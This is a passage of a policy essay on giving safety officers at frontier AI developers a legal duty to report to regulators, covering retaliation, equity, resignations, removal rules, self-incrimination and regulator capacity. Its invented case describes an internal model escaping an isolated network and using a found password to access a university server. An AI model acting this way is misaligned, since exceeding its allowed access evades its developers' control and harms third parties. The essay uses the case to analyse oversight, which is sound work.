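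The 82% figure comes from a sample of only a few dozen employees, all of whom had helped expose a major scandal. The sample left out people who persuaded their managers to fix a problem quietly, so the figure does not mean that four in five employees who report a problem will suffer for it. A safety officer who reported a near miss to a regulator in confidence would probably face less danger than someone who exposed a fraud in public, though colleagues might easily guess who had sent the report.

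Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. This suggests that rewards encourage people to come forward, and that the SEC's limits on rewards for compliance staff may discourage them from reporting.

### How to sideline an officer without dismissing them

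A company that wanted to avoid a lawsuit could keep the safety officer but make the job harder. It could stop inviting the officer to early meetings about a new model, move their best researchers to another team, or delay a request for computing power to run tests until the tests no longer mattered. The expert panel that examined Boeing heard from staff whose assignments had changed after they raised concerns.

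Retaliation laws also cover acts less severe than dismissal. California's Supreme Court held in 2005, in a discrimination case against L'Oréal, that a court can consider a series of smaller acts together. But an officer who was left out of four meetings and lost two researchers would find it hard to show that this was retaliation. Technology companies also reorganise frequently, often for good reasons, and a judge would struggle to tell whether a change like OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams had weakened the officer.

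Shares give a company more leverage over an officer than salary does. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which engineers at Anthropic had median total pay of about $557,000 a year, with equity making up 44% to 57% of pay. Shares usually vest over several years, so employees have to stay to receive them.

Suppose an officer earns $300,000 a year and has $900,000 in unvested shares. The company dismisses the officer for making a report, and a court rules in the officer's favour two years later. Double back pay on the salary alone would be $1.2 million. If the shares had tripled in value, the officer would have lost $600,000 in salary and $2.7 million in shares, so the award would cover little more than a third of the loss. The court might add damages for the shares, but Gitau and colleagues found little settled law on whether it would.

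A company may also be able to threaten an officer's vested shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The federal bill would stop companies from enforcing such contracts against whistleblowers, but not from asking employees to sign them. Employees who don't know their rights may therefore obey a contract that a court wouldn't enforce.

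Securities law deals with this more directly. Since 2011, an SEC rule has banned companies from impeding people who want to contact the agency. In 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' permission. The SEC did not need to show that the promise had silenced anyone.

Officers who depend on their employer for a visa have less time than any of these procedures allow. A worker on an H-1B visa, the most common type for skilled staff at American technology companies, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Gitau and colleagues want the government to let whistleblowers stay and work for up to two years at a time while their complaint is pending. Permission to stay could be worth more to such an officer than an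 award of double back pay several years later.

### What two resignations achieved

An officer who can no longer do the job properly can resign and go public. Two employees did this in the autumn of 2026, although neither was his company's safety officer.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that "Neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had left two months before his equity would have vested.

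Anthropic's leaders largely accepted Coxon's criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". He then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building more advanced models. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

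David Robinson, whose job was closer to a safety officer's, spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant. He also argued that OpenAI's method of releasing models and then fixing the problems it finds "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

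Both men drew a lot of attention to the risks, and Coxon got an unusually frank reply. Public pressure may have contributed to Amodei's promise that September to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, but Anthropic already worked with outside evaluators and might have made the promise anyway. Neither resignation stopped a particular model or gave the public much detail about any test. Former employees usually have to keep technical information confidential, so they can describe a company's culture more safely than its evidence.

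A regulator could have learned much more from Robinson in private. Someone who had prepared 12 safety reports would probably know which tests the company had shortened and which warnings its executives had rejected. If he had owed the regulator a direct duty during those launches, he might have had to report some of this while it could still act. After an officer resigns, the company chooses a replacement, and the officer can no longer see what happens to the next model.

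Whistleblower laws would have done little to protect Coxon. SB 53 does not cover posts on X, and it probably does not cover pretraining researchers' reports of catastrophic danger. An employee who resigns in protest also generally has no retaliation claim unless the employer has retaliated.

### Making the officer harder to remove

Some financial regulators protect compliance officers before any dispute begins. An American investment fund can appoint or remove its chief compliance officer only with the approval of its board, including most of the independent directors. The independent directors must also meet the officer at least once a year without management present. India's central bank told commercial banks in 2020 to appoint chief compliance officers for at least three years. A bank can remove one early only in exceptional circumstances and with its board's approval, and must tell the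 central bank beforehand.

India's rule would work well for frontier developers. If Anthropic or OpenAI had to tell a regulator two weeks before removing its safety officer, the regulator could speak to the officer while the officer still had access to the evidence. A fixed term would also let the officer resist pressure without worrying about being removed in a reorganisation. For the most serious misconduct, the company could suspend the officer on full pay as soon as it notified the regulator.

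Lawmakers could go further and require the regulator's consent to any dismissal, so a company that wanted to dismiss an officer for a report would first have to persuade the agency that received it. But the regulator would also have to judge disputes unrelated to safety. In a case like the dismissal at OpenAI in January, it would have to decide whether an executive had discriminated against a colleague, which AI experts have no special training to do. If the regulator refused, the company could also be left with an officer whom nobody there trusted, and executives would probably tell that officer as little as possible.

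Requiring the regulator's consent to a dismissal could also make the officer too dependent on the regulator. An officer who knew that only the agency could prevent their dismissal might hesitate to disagree with it, even when it was wrong about a model. Requiring advance notice and the approval of independent directors instead would avoid most of these problems, but it would protect the officer less where the directors usually side with the chief executive.

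Mandatory exit interviews would be cheaper. Whenever a safety officer left, for any reason, the regulator would interview them privately within a couple of weeks. If five developers each had three safety officers who stayed two years on average, the regulator would conduct seven or eight interviews a year. Because the interviews would be mandatory, officers would not have to explain to a future employer why they had chosen to talk to the government. The interviews would also reach people who resigned quietly after losing influence, whom retaliation law usually doesn't cover.

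The interviews would come too late to save the officer's job, and possibly too late to affect a release. Some officers would also say little because they wanted to work for another AI company or still had shares to sell. The law could help by requiring agreements with departing officers to explicitly permit them to speak to the regulator, and by forbidding companies to cancel officers' shares over what they tell the regulator. The regulator would also need to interview people like Robinson, who know a great deal about a company's safety tests but aren't in charge of them.

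None of these safeguards would stop a company from excluding an officer who still had the job. To prevent that, the regulator would need regular private meetings with the officer and records of what the officer had requested and received. If an officer requested 1,000 hours of computing time to test a model and got 100, the regulator could see the difference without deciding whether anyone meant to punish the officer.

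## How would a direct duty work inside a frontier developer?

The wording of a direct duty matters most in the first few days after an ambiguous warning, when a safety officer and a chief executive can see the same evidence and disagree about whether to tell anyone. The following case is invented, including the company, the model and all the times.

### An invented case, hour by hour

The company uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments on its own computers. This part is realistic, because developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

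| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 (Tuesday, 9 a.m.) | Monitoring software flags outgoing connections from a group of computers that should have no internet access. The model has been running experiments there. |
| 3 | An engineer confirms the connections but cannot tell whether the model or a faulty backup program made them. She tells the safety officer. |
| 8 | The model's transcripts show that it looked for a way out of the network to get data for its task. Forty minutes of logs are missing. The officer thinks there is a one in three chance that it succeeded. |
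| 12 | The officer recommends suspending the model and telling the regulator. The chief executive shuts down the affected computers, leaves the model running elsewhere, and wants a week to investigate before telling anyone outside. |
| 30 (Wednesday, 3 p.m.) | A university confirms that someone on the company's network logged in to its server with a valid password. The officer now thinks it 80% likely that the model did it. |
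| 180 (the next Tuesday, 9 p.m.) | The week ends. Investigators have recovered the logs. The model found the password in a shared file and used it to download the data. It did not copy its weights, and nobody suffered an injury. |

California and New York would probably not require a report of this, because nobody was hurt. To compare the designs fairly, we assume a broader definition of an incident, like the FRONTIER Act's, that includes loss of control without an injury. We also assume that this login qualifies and that the deadline is 72 hours after the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

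### The same week under four laws

| Design | What the officer must do | When the regulator learns of the login | What the officer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company duty only | Nothing outside the company | Between hour 102 and hour 252 | No penalty from the regulator |
| Permission to report | Nothing, but she may report | Whenever she or the company reports | No penalty for silence, but her career if she speaks |
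| Duty to report on reasonable belief | Report within 72 hours | By hour 102 | A penalty for silence, and her career if she speaks |
| Quarterly certification | Look for incidents and sign a statement | Up to about 110 days later | A penalty for a false statement |

If only the company had a duty to report, the dispute would be over what it believed on Wednesday afternoon. The chief executive could say that the company only suspected the model until investigators recovered the logs. The 72 hours would then start at hour 180, and the report would arrive at hour 252, ten and a half days after the alert. A regulator could reply that the university's message was enough and that the deadline had passed at hour 102, but only if it later found out about the message. If the law used California's period of 15 days from discovery instead, the report could arrive at hour 540, more than three weeks after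 the alert. The officer would have met her legal duty by telling the chief executive and, if he ignored her, the board.

If the officer were allowed but not required to report, she could call the regulator on Tuesday night, but she would have good reasons not to, since the cause might still be a backup program and the chief executive has just asked her to wait. In California, her report might go to the attorney general instead of the emergency office that receives the company's reports. The Institute for Law & AI points out that companies do not have to tell the emergency office about some of the dangers that employees may report, so each agency could have only part of the information.

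With a duty to report, the officer could tell the chief executive on Wednesday that the law required a report by Saturday afternoon. The chief executive could still have his week to investigate, but the regulator would hear about the login 78 hours before that week ended. It could then ask whether the model could reach the same password file from the computers where it was still running. Being able to ask this early is the main benefit of the duty in this case, since the model might have used the file again by the following Tuesday. If the backup program had turned out to be responsible for the login, the company would have been embarrassed for a few days and the chief executive would have been angry with the officer.

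Quarterly certification would have almost no effect in the first week after the alert. If the alert came on the tenth day of a quarter and the certificate was due 30 days after the quarter ended, the regulator might not learn of the login for about 110 days. But having to sign the certificate would probably make the officer search for other connections that the monitoring software had missed. Certification is better than a duty to report for finding incidents, but worse for disclosing them quickly.

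### When the deadline should start

The officer would have to report at hour 3 if suspicion triggered the duty, but the chief executive would get his whole week if the duty required certain knowledge. Reasonable belief is a better trigger than either, but lawyers could disagree about whether it arose at hour 8, when she thought the chance was one in three, or at hour 30. The frontier AI laws do not give a percentage.

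Lawmakers could avoid much of this argument by adding a second trigger. If the company found one of a few listed warning signs and could not explain it within 72 hours, the officer would have to report it as unexplained. The list might include connections from an isolated network, missing monitoring logs and unexpected copies of model weights. In this case she would report at hour 72, on Friday morning, without having to say that the model was responsible. Executives might accept a convenient explanation just before the deadline, so the officer should decide whether an explanation is good enough and record why.

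A short deadline produces thin reports, which is acceptable if the officer can add to them later. California and New York already let developers amend an incident report when they learn more, according to copies of the two laws from Counsel Stack and the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). Neither state requires it. A direct duty should require the officer to correct her first report when she learns that it was seriously wrong. In this case, she would have to tell the regulator at hour 180 that no weights had left the company, which would also help the company.

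### Where the report should go, and whether the company's report is enough

A company with customers across the US and Europe might have to report one incident to California, New York, two agencies in Illinois and the European AI Office. A compliance department can manage that, but an officer who faced a separate personal penalty for each missed report would spend much of the week on paperwork.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how the state laws let companies comply by following equivalent federal rules, which already reduces this problem for them. A developer that does this for incident reports in New York must send the state a copy at the same time. An officer could likewise report to one agency, which would pass on copies to the others. Until Congress creates a federal recipient, California's emergency office is the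 obvious choice, because most leading American developers have their headquarters in the state. The office would also have the company's report to compare with the officer's.

Comparing the officer's account with the company's would be useful. Suppose that on Friday the company reported "an unauthorised login caused by an exposed password", which was true but left out that the model had been looking for a way out of the network. If any company report discharged the officer's duty, she could legally say nothing more. But requiring her to report every incident separately would give the regulator two mostly identical accounts each time. American nuclear law offers a sensible compromise by exempting directors who know that the regulator already has adequate information. An AI law could give the officer a right to read the company's report and 24 hours to add anything important that it omitted.

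### What the officer should be punished for

Suppose the officer never contacted the regulator. She might have read the university's message and kept quiet. She might have told her staff on Tuesday not to show her the transcripts, so that she could truthfully deny having seen them. Or she might have been on a long flight and seen neither the message nor the transcripts.

A law that punished only knowing failures would cover an officer who kept quiet about the message. It would probably also cover one who refused to look, because American courts often treat "willful blindness" as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court defined this as believing that a fact is very likely true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The officer on the flight would not be liable. Under a negligence standard, the regulator could punish her too, so officers would report sooner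 and on weaker evidence.

Negligence is a better standard for the company because it can appoint a deputy and build an alert system that doesn't depend on one person. For the officer, knowledge is better, but the law should specify what she has to know. If she must know that the law required a report, almost any lawyer's memo saying it didn't would excuse her. If knowing the facts is enough, she could be punished for an honest mistake about an unclear definition. Lawmakers could make knowledge of the facts sufficient but give her a defence if she told an independent lawyer everything and followed the advice.

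She would also need protection if her report turned out to be wrong. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excuses a developer's misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. That test is a little too strict for an officer's first notice. A court reviewing the notice two years later might find that she was unreasonable to blame the model while forty minutes of logs were missing. The law should require only good faith for the first notice, and add the reasonableness test for the fuller report that follows.

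### If the post is vacant or several people share it

A company could escape the duty by leaving the job empty or by splitting it among three people. The first problem is easy to solve. The chief executive should have the duty until the company registers someone else, which would give that person a strong reason to fill the post.

When several people share the work, each of them should have to report what they know. Otherwise the head of safety could assume that the head of preparedness had called the regulator. One adequate report should satisfy the duty for all of them. New York could record who holds the duty in its register of company contacts, which large developers must update after any material change. The state could add the names of the safety officer and a deputy, and specify that replacing either of them is a material change.

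### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. This would matter if the officer had done something wrong, such as switching off an alarm on those computers a month earlier, and her report would help prosecutors prove it.

A safety officer could not use the Fifth Amendment to withhold the company's logs. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the president and only shareholder of two companies had to hand over their records even if they might incriminate him, because he held them for the companies, which have no privilege against self-incrimination. But prosecutors could not tell a jury that he personally had produced them.

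The privilege against self-incrimination may protect an officer from having to give her own account of what she knew. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a union official did not have to testify about the whereabouts of records he had failed to produce. The court has also overturned convictions of gamblers who refused to register with the tax authorities, since registering amounted to a confession. But in 1971 it upheld a California law that required drivers to stop and identify themselves after an accident, partly because driving is not a suspicious activity. Safety officers are more like drivers than gamblers in this respect, so a general duty to report would probably be upheld. An officer whose report would incriminate her might still be able to refuse to make it.

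Congress addressed the same problem in the Clean Water Act. A person in charge of a ship or an industrial site must report an oil spill immediately and can go to prison for up to five years for failing to. Prosecutors may not use the report against that person in a criminal case, except one for perjury or making a false statement. An AI law could copy this almost word for word. The officer would no longer have her main reason to stay silent, and prosecutors could still charge her over the alarm if they had independent evidence.

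Self-incrimination is less of a problem if the only penalties are civil. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), an oil operator complained that the government had used his own spill report to fine him. The Supreme Court held that the penalty was civil, so the Fifth Amendment privilege did not protect him.

### When the officer searches for the government

Some of the transcripts the officer's team read to investigate the login might contain private messages from staff or customers. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private employers acting on their own. Whether it applies is less clear when a law requires the employer to search.

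In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test workers for drugs after serious accidents and allowed them to run other tests. It held that even the optional tests counted as government searches, because officials had encouraged them, removed legal obstacles to them and wanted the results. The court still approved the tests because railway safety justified them.

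Federal law on child abuse images avoids most of this problem. Online platforms must report such images when they find them but do not have to look for them. For this reason, courts have generally treated the platforms' scanning as private, so prosecutors can use what the platforms find.

A duty to report what the officer already knows should be equally safe. A law that made her search every customer's conversations would be riskier, because if she found someone planning an attack, a court might exclude the evidence from the trial. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by limiting any compulsory search to the model's own actions and the company's systems. A regulator that wanted one customer's messages should get a warrant rather than ask the safety officer for them.

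### Public power in private hands

A stronger duty might give the officer legal power to stop the model herself. Opponents could object that Congress may not give government power to a private person. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry.

More recent cases depend mainly on whether a public agency stays in control. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, a private body that polices stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private company helps run, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions.

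The objection is fairly weak because the officer would have power only over her own employer, not over its competitors. Congress could weaken the objection further by making her order lapse after 72 hours unless the government confirmed it. A duty to report barely raises the issue, since someone who provides information exercises no public power.

A certificate could raise a different constitutional problem. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies explain how they defined and handled hate speech, because the state was compelling them to express opinions. A requirement to certify that a model's values are good enough would be easier to challenge than a requirement to report a fact, such as an unauthorised login.

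### Could any regulator use the report?

The officer's deadline for reporting to the regulator falls at 3 p.m. on a Saturday. Someone there has to read her report, understand it, and be able to act on it before the model finds the password file again.

California is better prepared for the first of these tasks than one might expect. Its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a 24-hour warning centre and takes AI reports through a portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. People who deal with hacking could quickly help the university secure its server, but they may be less able to tell whether the model was evading its developer or just looking for data. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California must make in implementing its law.

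The office competes for staff with the companies it watches. One of the people who wrote the Carnegie report now works at the office, while another has moved to Anthropic and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. The office also has little power to act on the officer's report. It can review the report and send it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but only the attorney general can sue the company, and SB 53 gives neither of them the power to order the company to stop using the model.

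That may change, because California published recommendations in November 2026 for wider incident reporting and for authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The officer's report would be much more useful to an agency with that power, but a mistaken report would also be more dangerous to the company.

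New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened its registration portal on 10 November (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). Its best feature is that large developers must share its running costs, so it can hire specialists without asking taxpayers for more money. It has no record yet, because the law takes effect in January. A proposed second RAISE Act would give the office more authority to examine how companies develop models, and would require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

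The European AI Office can investigate models and restrict their sale in Europe. Its small safety unit could assign a few specialists to the invented case for a week, but it could not handle a dozen such cases at once. The company could also argue that an unreleased model running on American computers was outside Europe's jurisdiction.

The US Commerce Department would have the strongest powers if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. An Under Secretary could issue emergency orders and, after an incident, require any of the largest developers to get an extra assessment from its verification organisation. The extra assessment would be a good response here because the verifiers would already know the company's systems. The department now has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models with developers' agreement, but the post of Under Secretary does not exist yet.

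The need for security clearances is another reason to choose a federal regulator. If the model had broken into a weapons laboratory instead of a university, some of the evidence might be classified. State officials would normally need a federal agency to sponsor their clearances, and American agencies might not share the evidence with EU regulators at all. Any regulator that received officers' reports would need at least a few cleared staff and a secure room where they could talk to the officers.

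### Sharing reports safely

A single state agency is unlikely to see enough incidents to recognise a pattern. If three developers' models had used passwords from shared files in the same month, a regulator who knew about all three could warn other developers. Narayan proposes that New York share AI safety reports securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. He argues that this would not need new legislation.

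New York's office already has discretion to send incident reports to other government bodies, and the reports remain exempt from New York's public records law. But New York cannot change another state's records law. Before sending a report, the office would need to know that a journalist, or a foreign intelligence service posing as one, could not obtain a copy from the recipient through a records request.

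California also keeps incident reports out of its public records system. CalMatters (2025) noted that even the copies for lawmakers may lack details that companies call trade secrets. This frustrates anyone who wants to check how well the law works, but the officer's report would partly describe how to get out of the company's network. A reasonable compromise would be to share a short summary widely and keep the technical details with one agency, which would record everyone who opened them.

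The FRONTIER Act would allow much wider sharing by letting any state attorney general opt in to receive developers' incident reports. Up to 50 offices might then hold a copy, which would make it more likely that someone notices a pattern but would also give hackers more targets. Most states elect their attorneys general, and some will be running for governor and might use the reports for political gain.

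### Political pressure on the officer

A government could misuse the officer's warning or pressure her to soften it. If the invented company had criticised the president a month earlier, officials might use her Saturday report, with its 80% estimate, as an excuse to shut down the model. If the military depended on the model, an official might call her on Thursday to ask whether she was really sure.

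New York's AI office reports to the head of the state's Department of Financial Services, and a former head of that department has already faced an accusation of this kind. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, when she ran the department, used her power over insurers to press them to stop doing business with the NRA because of its politics. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

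AI safety is also becoming partisan. In announcing California's recommendations, Governor Gavin Newsom accused Donald Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". He may be right about federal policy, but a company that supported the president might reasonably worry about giving the governor's office the power to turn off its models. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successors would hold any such power, and legislators should consider how a politician they distrust might use it.

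The U.S. House of Representatives' text lets the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, decide on emergency orders. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, but does not need their agreement. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists several checks. A final order needs a written finding, the developer can get a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and a federal court in Washington can review the order. Congress also receives a copy of every order.

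These checks are good, but a provisional order can begin on a preliminary finding and last 45 days, and that finding could be based almost entirely on the officer's report. Congress could require the Secretary to have evidence besides the officer's opinion, such as the logs or the university's account, before acting. In the invented case, getting that evidence would take a few hours, because the university could confirm the login by telephone.

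The officer also needs protection from informal pressure by officials, which leaves no order for a court to review. A law could require officials to record every conversation with her about a model and forbid them to ask her to change her findings. It could also let her send the same report to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. She might still worry about offending a regulator that could fine her, so the agency should have to prove any charge against her before an independent judge.
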